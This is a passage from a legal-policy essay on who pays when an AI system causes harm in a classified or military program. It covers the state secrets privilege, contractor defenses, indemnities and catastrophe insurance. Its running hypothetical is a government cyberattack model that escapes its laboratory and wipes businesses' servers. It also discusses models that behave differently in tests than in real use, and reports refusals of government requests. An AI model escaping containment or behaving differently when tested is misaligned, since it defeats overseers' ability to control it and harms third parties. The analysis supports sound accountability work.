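Officials can sometimes use the privilege to avoid confirming what the public already knows. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into his alleged torture at a secret CIA prison in Poland. Much of the story was already public, partly through the interrogators' own memoirs. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a divided Supreme Court blocked the request. Courthouse News reported that Justice Stephen Breyer acknowledged the information was available unofficially. He reasoned, however, that the contractors could not testify without confirming or denying that the prison existed.

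Howe wrote in *Fractured majority allows government to withhold information on torture* that the decision could make the privilege easier to use. In February 2025, a federal judge cited the decision in a ruling about the CIA and WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, according to ScheerPost's *Burying the CIA's Assange Secrets* (2025).

The Supreme Court also ruled in 2022 on *FBI v. Fazaga*, in which three members of Muslim communities in Southern California allege that the FBI paid an informant, Craig Monteilh, to gather information about Muslims solely because of their religion. A trial judge had dismissed claims in the case in 2012 on state secrets grounds. The Court held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not override the privilege, Law360 reported, and sent the case back.

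In December 2024, an appeals court revived some of the claims (Berzon, 2024, *Reversal of State-Secrets Dismissal*). The court agreed that some of the evidence was privileged but said that this alone did not justify dismissal. The government would have to show that excluding the evidence deprived it of a valid defense, or that continuing the case created an unacceptable risk of disclosure. Government lawyers objected that judges would then be using privileged evidence to decide the merits, when they should exclude it.

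On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court set aside the 2024 ruling without deciding who was right. The government had reported that Monteilh now said he had orchestrated the suit as revenge on the FBI, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026). The plaintiffs pointed out that he had not recanted under oath. A trial judge must now reconsider the case. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the government must prove a secret defense valid before secrecy can end a suit.

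### An accident in a classified AI program

Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government has already used the privilege to defeat a suit alleging that it had infringed a patent and copyrighted material for object-identification software. A suit over an accident would raise harder problems. If the cyberattack model that wiped the freight company's servers had escaped from a classified government laboratory, the evidence of how it got out and who was at fault would be in that laboratory.

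The company would want the laboratory's logs most, because they record what the model did and when. The logs would probably also describe attack methods and the systems the model was practising on, so the government could easily show a reasonable danger. A judge might still order officials to release a few harmless entries, such as the time the laboratory's network first contacted the company's servers. But officials could object that even this would confirm that the program exists. After Zubaydah, a newspaper story naming the laboratory would not necessarily defeat that objection.

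Evaluations, the tests that staff ran on the model beforehand, could show that officials knew it tended to escape and went ahead regardless. They would be equivalent to the neglected order to modify the bomber's exhaust. An enemy could also learn from them what the model can do and where it fails, so the case for secrecy is stronger than it was for most of the B-29 report. Stephens describes a similar suit in which Nira Schwartz, a former employee of the military contractor TRW, alleged that the firm had falsified test documents for a missile defense technology that could not tell missiles from decoys. The court dismissed the case in February 2003 after the government claimed that disclosing key evidence would endanger national security.

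An expert for the freight company might also ask for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. The expert could then run the model again under the same conditions to see whether it escaped. A judge would almost certainly refuse the request, because releasing the weights would mean handing over a cyberweapon. Reading them in chambers would not help, since nobody can judge a model's safety by looking through billions of numbers. An independent expert with a security clearance could test the model inside the laboratory and report to the judge, but the Reynolds test does not require the government to allow this.

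Vinson's majority could deny the widows the report because the secret equipment had apparently played no part in the crash. In the AI accident, the secret system is the cause, so the freight company would have a greater need for the evidence, and a judge should examine the government's claim more carefully. But need can never outweigh a valid claim, and a fair trial would be harder to hold without the evidence. The government might also say that it needs classified records to prove its defense, which is that officials weighed the risk of escape against an urgent military need. That may be a protected policy judgment under the Federal Tort Claims Act. Under the appeals court's 2024 approach in Fazaga, a judge would have had to check whether that defense was valid before dismissing the suit.

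If a contractor ran the laboratory, the freight company could sue the contractor instead. The government could still intervene to claim the privilege, as it did when Zubaydah sought testimony from Mitchell and Jessen. The contractor could not claim the privilege to hide its own mistakes, or waive the privilege to release logs that might show it was not at fault.

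## When a military contractor can be sued

A company that works for the military does not inherit the government's immunity, but it can defeat some injury suits by showing that it did what officials told it to do. This is called the government contractor defense. Whether an AI developer can use it depends largely on how closely officials controlled the behavior that caused the harm.

### The helicopter hatch

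In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut, and other equipment obstructed the handle. The Feres rule prevented his family from suing the government over a death in military service, so his father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, and a jury awarded him $725,000.

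An appeals court overturned the award, and the case went to the Supreme Court as *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). Congress had never passed a law protecting military contractors from such suits, but five of the nine justices recognized a defense. Justice Antonin Scalia based it on the discretionary function exception. He wrote that choosing a design for military equipment is a protected policy judgment because officials may trade some safety for effectiveness in combat. If injured people could sue the manufacturer over the same choice, he reasoned, the firm would refuse to build the design or raise its prices, and the government would then pay for a decision that the exception is meant to protect from lawsuits.

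Under Boyle, a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if officials approved "reasonably precise specifications", the equipment conformed to them, and the firm warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The first two conditions show that an official considered the feature in question. Scalia added the warning requirement because a firm would otherwise have a reason to hide dangers, since disclosing them might lose it the contract and staying quiet would not make it liable.

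Manufacturers remain liable for a good deal under this test. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can include a safety feature that state law requires and still fulfil the contract, so people can sue if the feature is missing. Similarly, an official who orders a standard helicopter by its model number has not chosen which way the hatch opens, so people can sue over that design too.

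Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the approval might be only a "rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. Sikorsky could escape liability even if any competent engineer would have found the fault in the hatch, because Sikorsky had missed it and officials had approved the drawings. The defense would also block suits by civilians, such as children on the beach if the helicopter had crashed there. An appeals court addressed part of this objection a year later in *Trevino v. General Dynamics*, a suit over five Navy divers who died in a submarine's diving chamber. It held that a signature on drawings counts as approval only if officials actually evaluated the design, and General Dynamics remained liable.

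### Yearsley and GEO Group

An older rule covers contractors that work for the government. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), a company built dikes on the Missouri River under a federal contract, and the redirected water washed away about 95 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government could lawfully order the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

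Many lower courts came to treat Yearsley as giving contractors a share of the government's own immunity. A defendant with immunity can appeal at once if a judge refuses to dismiss the case, which may delay a trial for years. GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention center in Colorado, tried to appeal this way after detainees sued over its work rules. The company had made them clean common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other jobs. GEO argued that the immigration agency had authorized these practices, but the trial judge found that the company had developed the rules itself.

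In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, a February 2026 decision reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court held that Yearsley provides only a defense. A contractor that invokes it is arguing that it acted lawfully, and if the judge disagrees, the contractor must wait until the case ends to appeal. In *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1*, Walsh, Sacilotto and colleagues (2026) expect that, as a result, more plaintiffs will sue and more contractors will go through discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. For someone outside a secretive program, the information from discovery may be worth nearly as much as the damages.

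### The bombing at Bagram

On Veterans Day in 2016, a worker named Ahmad Nayeb wore a suicide vest as he walked toward a five-kilometer race at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, Nayeb detonated the vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and is permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a far greater tragedy.

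Nayeb had got his job through Afghan First, a military policy that required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. The Army vetted him, learned that he had been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. He worked in a vehicle yard for a subcontractor of Fluor, the base's logistics contractor. Base rules required Fluor to escort him and keep him in constant view whenever he was away from his work site. Instead, Fluor relied on a sign-out system that another Afghan employee ran. Nayeb checked out tools he did not need for his job and used them to build the bomb on the base. On the day of the attack he went undetected for nearly an hour. Army investigators called Fluor's complacency and poor supervision "the primary contributing factor".

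Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law, and the lower courts ruled against him. Some courts had for years extended the combatant activities exception to contractors, as in *Koohi v. United States*, a case about an airliner that an American warship shot down. In Hencely's case, the lower courts applied a version that barred suits against a contractor over its part in combat activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military.

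Six Supreme Court justices rejected that rule in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on April 22, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the exception protects the military's own decisions. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but not to let Nayeb wander around the base or borrow tools he did not need for his job. If the government neither ordered nor authorized what a contractor did, the contractor can face an ordinary negligence suit, even over events in a war zone. Thomas also pointed out that American courts have awarded damages over wartime conduct since the country's early years. In an 1804 case, a Navy captain who had seized a Danish ship on orders was liable to its owner because the orders exceeded the president's legal powers.

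Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, thought the trial would put war policy before a jury. Fluor plans to blame the Army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base. Its lawyers may demand sensitive documents and question commanders about why they accepted the risk. The court might have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016. Alito also worried that contractors would weigh a commander's orders against what a jury might think years later.

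Alito's concern about disclosure is reasonable, and the government has not ruled out invoking the state secrets privilege. But Hencely cannot sue the Army, so if he could not sue Fluor either, no court would examine why nobody was watching Nayeb. The decision revived his suit but did not settle whether Fluor was negligent. His best evidence is the Army's investigation. If a contractor's AI model escaped from a classified laboratory, the equivalent report might stay secret for decades, as the report on the B-29 crash did.

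### The Boyle test and frontier models

Lawyers for contractors disagree about how much Hencely changed. Robert Wagman told Bloomberg Law that it changed nothing (*Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, 2026). Alex Sarria called the new standard unworkable because the government asks contractors to support almost every part of a military mission without always telling them how. An AI developer would face an extreme form of this problem, because officials can tell it what a model is for, but neither they nor the developer decides most of the model's individual actions.

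Sikorsky's engineers drew the hatch, but a frontier model's behavior emerges from training, with data and methods the developer chooses. Government customers tend to specify results. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records The Intercept had sued to obtain. This is close to specifying an air conditioner's cooling capacity, since the developer must work out how to achieve the result. Koesters and Lemons, in *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, argue that every part of the Boyle test is harder to satisfy for AI, partly because AI specifications tend to be functional.

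Still, a contract that demands few refusals could protect the developer against one kind of claim. Suppose an operator uses the model to attack the wrong network, and the victims argue that a careful developer would have trained it to refuse. If officials had considered that refusal and ruled it out, state law would require what the contract prohibited, as it did with the hatch. Such contracts may become more common, since a Pentagon memo quoted in Lawfare directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses. But such a contract would do little to protect a developer whose model broke out of a test network, because no official asked for that behavior.

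Officials could write more precise specifications. They might approve the training data, set a maximum rate of escape attempts in a standard test, and run that test themselves before accepting the model. This would strengthen the developer's defense, but it would mean that someone in government had examined the danger. Under Trevino, those officials would have to understand what they were approving. Skubisz-Gonzalez, in *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?*, doubts that precise specifications were possible for IVAS, an Army mixed-reality headset that Microsoft began developing in 2018. The Army judged the headset by whether soldiers accepted it, but auditors found that the product description included no measure of acceptance.

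Showing that a model conformed to its specifications would be harder than checking which way a hatch opens. A model can behave differently each time it runs, so the specification would have to set a maximum failure rate. Suppose the contract allows one escape attempt in 10,000 runs. If the developer tests the model 1,000 times and sees no attempts, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the limit. It would need about 30,000 runs without an attempt to show that the model met the specification, and even those would prove little if the model behaved differently in tests than in real use.

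If the contract allowed one failure in 10,000, the developer might argue after an accident that this was the permitted failure and the model had still met the contract's specifications. A judge could accept this, reasoning that officials had knowingly tolerated some risk. The victims would reply that officials had chosen a number without considering this kind of failure, and it is hard to predict who would win. The developer would also have to prove which version of the model was running, which could be difficult because developers update models often and an agency may train one further on its own data.

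The warning requirement would probably produce the most useful information. Developers know more than their customers about how their models fail, because they see internal test results and reports from other users. A developer would lose the defense if it knew its model had tried to leave a test network and did not tell an agency that was unaware of this. But Boyle requires warnings only about dangers the supplier knows of, so a firm can reduce what it has to disclose by testing less. The warnings also go to the agency, which can classify them.

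Boyle may not cover AI models at all. Walsh and colleagues explain that appeals courts disagree about whether the defense extends beyond military equipment to civilian purchases and services. The appeals court whose territory includes California, where several leading developers are based, has generally limited it to military equipment. A developer defending a military model might want to argue that the model is equipment and not a service, the opposite of OpenAI's position in the chatbot cases.

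A contractor may also need classified documents to prove its defense. CACI supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and in 2024 a jury awarded $42 million to three former detainees who said they had been tortured. CACI argued that the state secrets privilege had denied it a fair trial, but the argument failed on appeal, according to Bloomberg Law. The detainees had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in American courts over some violations of international law. Koesters and Lemons suggest that people could bring similar claims over AI systems that select targets. Such claims would matter to victims abroad, who generally cannot use the Federal Tort Claims Act.

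### Public Law 85-804 and the SAFETY Act

A developer that doubts its legal defense can ask the government to promise in advance to pay its losses. Public Law 85-804, which Congress passed in 1958, lets agencies with defense functions agree to unusual contract terms when these would help national defense. Agencies have used it to indemnify contractors against risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". (A separate law, the Price-Anderson Act, covers nuclear reactors.) Only the head of the department or agency can grant the indemnity, and the firm must first describe the danger and its own insurance coverage.

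Accident victims can still sue the firm, but the government pays what the firm owes them, including legal costs, beyond what insurance covers. The government still pays if the firm was ordinarily careless, but not if the firm's principal officials committed willful misconduct or acted in bad faith. The government may also take control of the firm's defense in court.

The Navy has indemnified builders of nuclear-powered ships in this way. In 1998 the Army did the same for the maker of its anthrax vaccine, because the vaccine might harm some people and fail to protect others. KBR, which repaired Iraqi oil facilities for the Army after the 2003 invasion, was also indemnified when soldiers sued it over exposure to a toxic chemical at a water treatment plant. An Oregon jury awarded twelve of them $85 million in 2012, but an appeals court later threw out the judgment because the Oregon court had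 no jurisdiction over KBR. Officials had classified the indemnity clause, and the public learned of it through the litigation. When an indemnity is secret, investors and legislators cannot tell that a firm does not bear the risk of its own work.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects sellers of technology meant to prevent terrorist attacks or limit the harm they cause. The Department of Homeland Security grants the protection, which can cover sales to private customers as well as to the government. A "designation" caps the seller's liability at an amount of insurance the department sets and rules out punitive damages. With a further "certification", courts presume the government contractor defense applies unless the seller deceived the department or willfully withheld information during the application process.

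Both protections apply only to claims arising from an act that the Secretary of Homeland Security finds to be terrorism. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM sued more than a thousand victims to establish that its security contractor's certification barred their claims under the Act. The department had not found the shooting to be terrorism, and MGM agreed to settle for up to $800 million.

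Some makers of specialized AI products have SAFETY Act protection, including ZeroEyes, whose software looks for guns in camera footage. A frontier developer might be able to seek protection for a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, but a general-purpose model would fit the Act poorly, and the Act would not cover an accidental escape from a laboratory because that is not terrorism. It is unclear whether any frontier developer has sought a SAFETY Act designation or an indemnity under Public Law 85-804. Firms need not announce their applications, and officials may classify an indemnity, as they did with KBR's.

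Developers and other contractors have reasons to want more protection. David Panzer, another contractors' lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that after Hencely, firms may seek indemnities or build the risk into their prices. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill that would limit suits over catastrophic harm caused by AI. The bill would protect a developer only if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

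Congress could give contractors more protection. For atomic weapons tests, it made the United States the defendant in place of the contractors, so victims faced the government's immunities. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026) cites that law as one way Congress could respond to *Hencely*, but notes that Congress could also limit contractors' protection.

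### A $5 billion loss under five arrangements

Suppose an AI model wipes the servers of thousands of American businesses in peacetime and causes $5 billion in losses. Assume the victims can prove carelessness and that state law lets them recover the whole amount. The developer has $500 million of insurance and can pay another $2.5 billion before it goes bankrupt. In the contract cases, the developer's own staff were running the model.

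| Arrangement | Whom victims can sue | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial sale | The developer | Insurer $0.5 billion, developer $2.5 billion, victims $2 billion |
| Contract that leaves the design to the developer | The developer | The same, if the evidence is available |
| Contract that dictates the design | The developer, which has a strong defense | Victims, $5 billion |
| Contract with an 85-804 indemnity | The developer | Insurer $0.5 billion, government $4.5 billion |
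| State-run program | The government | Government $5 billion if staff broke a binding rule; victims $5 billion if officials made a policy judgment |

A developer could be worse off under a contract that leaves the design to it than in a commercial sale. Suppose the agency was equally to blame because it had connected the laboratory to the internet. As Alito pointed out about Fluor, some states make one careless party pay all the compensation when another is immune. In such a state, the developer would owe the full $5 billion. The logs the victims needed might also be classified.

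If the contract dictated the feature that caused the accident and the developer gave the required warnings, the victims would probably lose against both the developer and the agency. The developer would rely on Boyle, and the agency would be protected because its choice of design was a policy judgment. The victims could then only hope for a special act of Congress.

The victims do best under the indemnified contract, because the government can pay what the developer cannot. But the developer pays nothing itself, so the prospect of damages gives it little reason to be careful. Its managers might still worry about losing future contracts. If its principal officials had acted in bad faith, the indemnity would not apply, and the victims could collect only from the developer's $3 billion. An indemnity would also do them little good if the government had dictated the design, because government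 lawyers controlling the developer's defense could use Boyle to avoid paying.

In the state-run program, the government could owe the full $5 billion or nothing for the same accident, depending on whether its instruction to disconnect the laboratory was a binding rule or only advice.

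## Insurance for reactors, AI companies and governments

An indemnity determines who pays after an accident. A private insurer also has reason to act beforehand, because it loses money on accidents that its customers could have prevented. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do, partly because they are better at gathering information about risk.

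### How insurers can prevent accidents

An insurer can charge riskier customers more. It may inspect a customer's premises to judge the risk, and it can require particular precautions before it agrees to cover anything. It can make the customer pay the first part of any loss, and refuse a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms. If a law or a lender requires insurance, a customer the insurer refuses to cover may have to stop work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that insurers sometimes pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules, since either can reduce claims across an industry.

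Insurance can also make customers careless because someone else will pay for their mistakes, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for a firm that specializes in AI insurance, accepts that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, and a better-isolated test network would halve that chance for $40 million a year. The network would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth building. But a developer that would go bankrupt after paying $3 billion would reduce its own expected liability by only $15 million a year by building it. If the law made the developer buy $10 billion of insurance, and the insurer could check the network, the premium would fall by about $50 million and the developer would build it. If the insurer could not check,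 the premium would stay the same, and the developer would have even less reason to build the network than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the accident.

### Nuclear power plants

Commercial nuclear power is the most promising example of insurers doing this job well. In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry owes after an accident but ensures that some money is available. Reactor owners must accept all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defenses.

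According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must buy private insurance for each site to cover the first $500 million of compensation. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. Older accounts put this shared fund at about $13 billion because each reactor's maximum was $131 million before the inflation adjustment described in Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023). A 5% surcharge on the owners can bring the total, including the private insurance, to about $16.3 billion.

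The government has not promised to pay, although it is often described as the final layer. Congress would have to decide whether to provide more money and where to find it. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the industry's limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Victims might also have to wait, because owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor each year. At that rate, the shared fund would take more than six years to pay out in full.

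No American nuclear accident has used up the private insurance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to the most claims, and insurers paid about $71 million in compensation and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

All of this private liability insurance comes from one pool, American Nuclear Insurers, in which many insurance companies share the risk. According to its *Engineering for Safety*, the pool's engineers inspect plants during design, construction and operation, and recommend ways to make accidents less likely. They also give each site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body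 that usually keeps the index private. The pool therefore seems able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

It is less clear that the surcharges make any plant safer. The pool's engineers stay in touch with the commission and the institute, so all three may rely on some of the same information. The premium is also small compared with a plant's revenue. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025, and a large reactor sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity a year. Even a surcharge that doubled the premium would hardly affect the owner's decisions. If the pool prevents accidents, it probably does so mainly through inspections and advice.

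There is better evidence that the insurers understood the overall danger. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated once every 20,000 years. A 1992 Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of actual incidents showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

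The shared fund gives owners a reason to watch each other. If one plant caused $10 billion in damage, the owners would owe $100 million for each of their reactors, however safe their own plants were. They inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recounts how the institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by telling the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the two executives had ignored its warnings.

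### Energy Department contractors

Price-Anderson works differently for the contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites, including weapons plants with a history of concealed accidents. The law caps their liability at $16.6 billion per accident in the United States, and the department can indemnify them for the full amount. When it does, no private insurer has money at stake or a financial reason to inspect.

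In 1988 Congress gave contractors another reason to be careful when it let the department fine them for breaking nuclear safety rules. Employees and directors who break the rules knowingly and willfully can also be prosecuted. A fine works a little like a higher premium, since an unsafe contractor may have to pay even if no accident happens. But the department has to discover the violation and then punish a firm doing the department's own work. A nonprofit contractor's fines also can't exceed its management fee under the contract.

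In 2021 the department asked whether private insurers could cover its contractors, and American Nuclear Insurers (2021) replied by letter. Congress kept the indemnity and in 2024 extended the department's power to grant it until 2065. Congress could attach similar fines to an indemnity for a classified AI laboratory, but they would be of little use without inspectors cleared to enter.

### AI insurance in 2026

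Most corporate insurance policies date from before the AI boom and do not mention AI, so they probably cover some AI accidents by default. Insurers call this silent coverage, and many now want to end it. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard wording for American policies, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose coverage because of a plaintiff's allegation alone.

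*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. Insurers do not have to use the exclusions once approved, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

Some insurers also sell new policies for particular AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that some insurers advertise cover for models that become less accurate over time, and others for chatbots that make things up. The study relied on insurers' public statements, so it cannot show which claims they would pay. CSIS reports that these specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million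 per customer.

Frontier developers need far more than that. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although people familiar with the policy disagreed about the figure. Even if $300 million is right, Oregon alone is suing for almost seven times as much. Insurers hesitate to offer more partly because a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once. They can afford to cover house fires because insured houses rarely all burn down at the same time.

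Some developers have therefore considered insuring themselves. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that they might set aside investors' money for claims, and that Anthropic is using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have also explored captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company's risks. Self-insurance can provide money for victims, but it need not involve an outsider who can inspect the company's work or refuse to cover it.

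Developers also leave some losses with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms generally limit its liability to a customer to the fees from the previous twelve months. The customer's insurer may have to pay the rest, but the insurer has no right to inspect OpenAI.

CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of how American businesses use AI. That is plausible for a small firm whose clients require it, but the shortage of cover has not stopped frontier developers from training more capable models. The law requires reactor owners to buy liability insurance, but AI developers have no comparable duty to insure against catastrophes, so an insurer cannot stop a dangerous project by refusing to cover it if investors are still willing to fund it.

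### Lessons from cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would make AI much safer even if they offered more cover. Their evidence comes from more than two decades of insurance against hacking and other computer failures. Cyber insurers had little data because victims did not have to report most attacks. They judged a customer's security mainly by long questionnaires, which often didn't show whether the customer had set up its defenses properly.

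An insurer that demanded a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, and companies that improved their security often paid no less for insurance. Insurers also did not know which precautions worked best. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want anyone to record what defenses had been in place, in case the information came up in a lawsuit. If AI insurers' lawyers also avoided such records, families like the Raines would find it harder to learn what a developer had done.

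Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced their overall risk fairly well. In 2017, the year of the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they spent only about a third of their premiums on claims. But an insurer can make a profit without knowing which customers are careless, and Trout concedes that these figures are little evidence of how well insurers priced individual customers' risk.

A more persuasive reply is that insurance for catastrophic AI accidents could work more like nuclear insurance. Trout would require a few leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they owned jointly, and would bar them from using captive insurers instead. With no competitor to undercut it, the joint insurer could insist on proper inspections and pay for safety research that helped all its members. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has also called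 for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model.

This would deal with competition between insurers but not with the lack of data. Reactors change slowly and engineers understand many of the ways they fail, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) accepts that records of past losses will go out of date too quickly. It suggests basing premiums partly on performance tests, much as cyber insurers can hire people to try to break into a customer's systems. These tests might work well for common failures, but it will be much harder to check whether they predict catastrophes that have never happened.

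Insurers have also missed dangers they were not looking for. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost, and the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. The nuclear pool also had the advantage of working alongside a federal agency that licenses and inspects every commercial reactor. The pool's record therefore supports adding insurance to government inspection more than it supports replacing inspection with insurance.

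### Why the government rarely buys insurance

The US government normally bears its own losses instead of buying insurance. Under a long-standing rule, federal agencies may not spend their budgets on insurance against accidents unless Congress has authorized it. The government is large enough to absorb most losses, and a premium would have to cover an insurer's costs and profit as well as the expected claims. Self-insurance usually saves taxpayers money, but it also means that no insurer examines a program or prices its risks before an accident.

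Congress set up the Judgment Fund in 1956 so that it would not have to approve money for each court award against the government. The fund has no annual limit. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, an agency pays settlements of up to $2,500 from its own budget, and the fund generally pays larger ones. An agency may therefore lose less of its budget by causing a $10 billion accident than by settling a few minor car crashes.

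Suppose a government laboratory, rather than a company, had to decide whether to spend $40 million a year on the better-isolated test network. The network would still prevent $50 million of expected damage a year, but the laboratory would probably have $40 million less in its budget and no offsetting saving. Officials might build the network anyway because they worried about the victims, a scandal or an angry congressional committee. None of these pressures depends on an accurate estimate of the risk, and secrecy weakens the pressure from scandal and Congress.

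Congress can make agencies pay legal claims from their own budgets. The No FEAR Act of 2002 requires agencies to repay the Judgment Fund for awards and settlements over discrimination or whistleblower retaliation. A similar rule for AI accidents would give officials a financial reason to prevent them. But it would have no effect when immunity defeated the victims' claims, and Congress might give an important military program more money to make up for the loss. If the program's budget were classified, outsiders could not tell whether Congress had done so.

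### War exclusions

Private insurers generally do not cover war, because it can cause enormous losses to many customers at once. They may sell war cover separately, but they can withdraw it when fighting starts. According to CSIS, when insurers removed war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz on March 5, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the route became too risky for shipowners. Losing cover does not constrain navies in the same way, because they do not need commercial insurance to sail.

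Whether a war exclusion applies is less certain when a cyberattack spreads beyond its target. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, which damaged companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, but some refused to pay because Merck's policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, reasoning that the exclusion applied to military action and not to malware that had hit a drug company. Merck later settled with the remaining insurers. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, now requires its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their specialist cyber policies.

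These exclusions could affect the freight company even though it has no part in any war. If a military AI model wiped the company's servers during an attack on an enemy, the combatant activities exception would probably prevent the company from suing the government, and its own insurer might also refuse to pay. If the model instead escaped by accident during a peacetime test, the insurer would find it harder to call the incident an act of war. Secrecy might help the company, because an insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and that would be hard if the origin of the attack was classified.

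An insurer that pays the freight company normally acquires its right to sue whoever caused the damage. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that insurers can bring such claims under the Federal Tort Claims Act. An insurer that had paid thousands of victims would have more money and expertise to investigate than any of them, but the government could still defeat its suit with the same immunities and the state secrets privilege.

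## Customers, investors and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Customers and investors, like insurers, can set conditions for an AI company before anything goes wrong, because the company wants their money. A hospital that buys access to a model can ask to see safety tests or demand to be told quickly about security breaches. An investor can ask for a board seat, and the shareholders of a public company can usually vote on its directors.

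Cases in which a private customer made a frontier developer safer in this way are hard to find. Customers have more reason to worry about harm to themselves than about harm to strangers, and most are too small to negotiate over standard terms such as OpenAI's cap on its liability. Some want fewer safeguards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, as Judge Rita Lin recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agency's complaint made the model less restrictive, which was probably sensible for a public health agency.

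Lin also describes one customer, the American military, that demanded caution and got it. A defense security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model that Anthropic supplies before approving it for operations, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. Few private customers could insist on as much. But these checks protect the military from leaks and unreliable software, not the people it might harm by using the model as it intends.

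### The demand for "all lawful uses"

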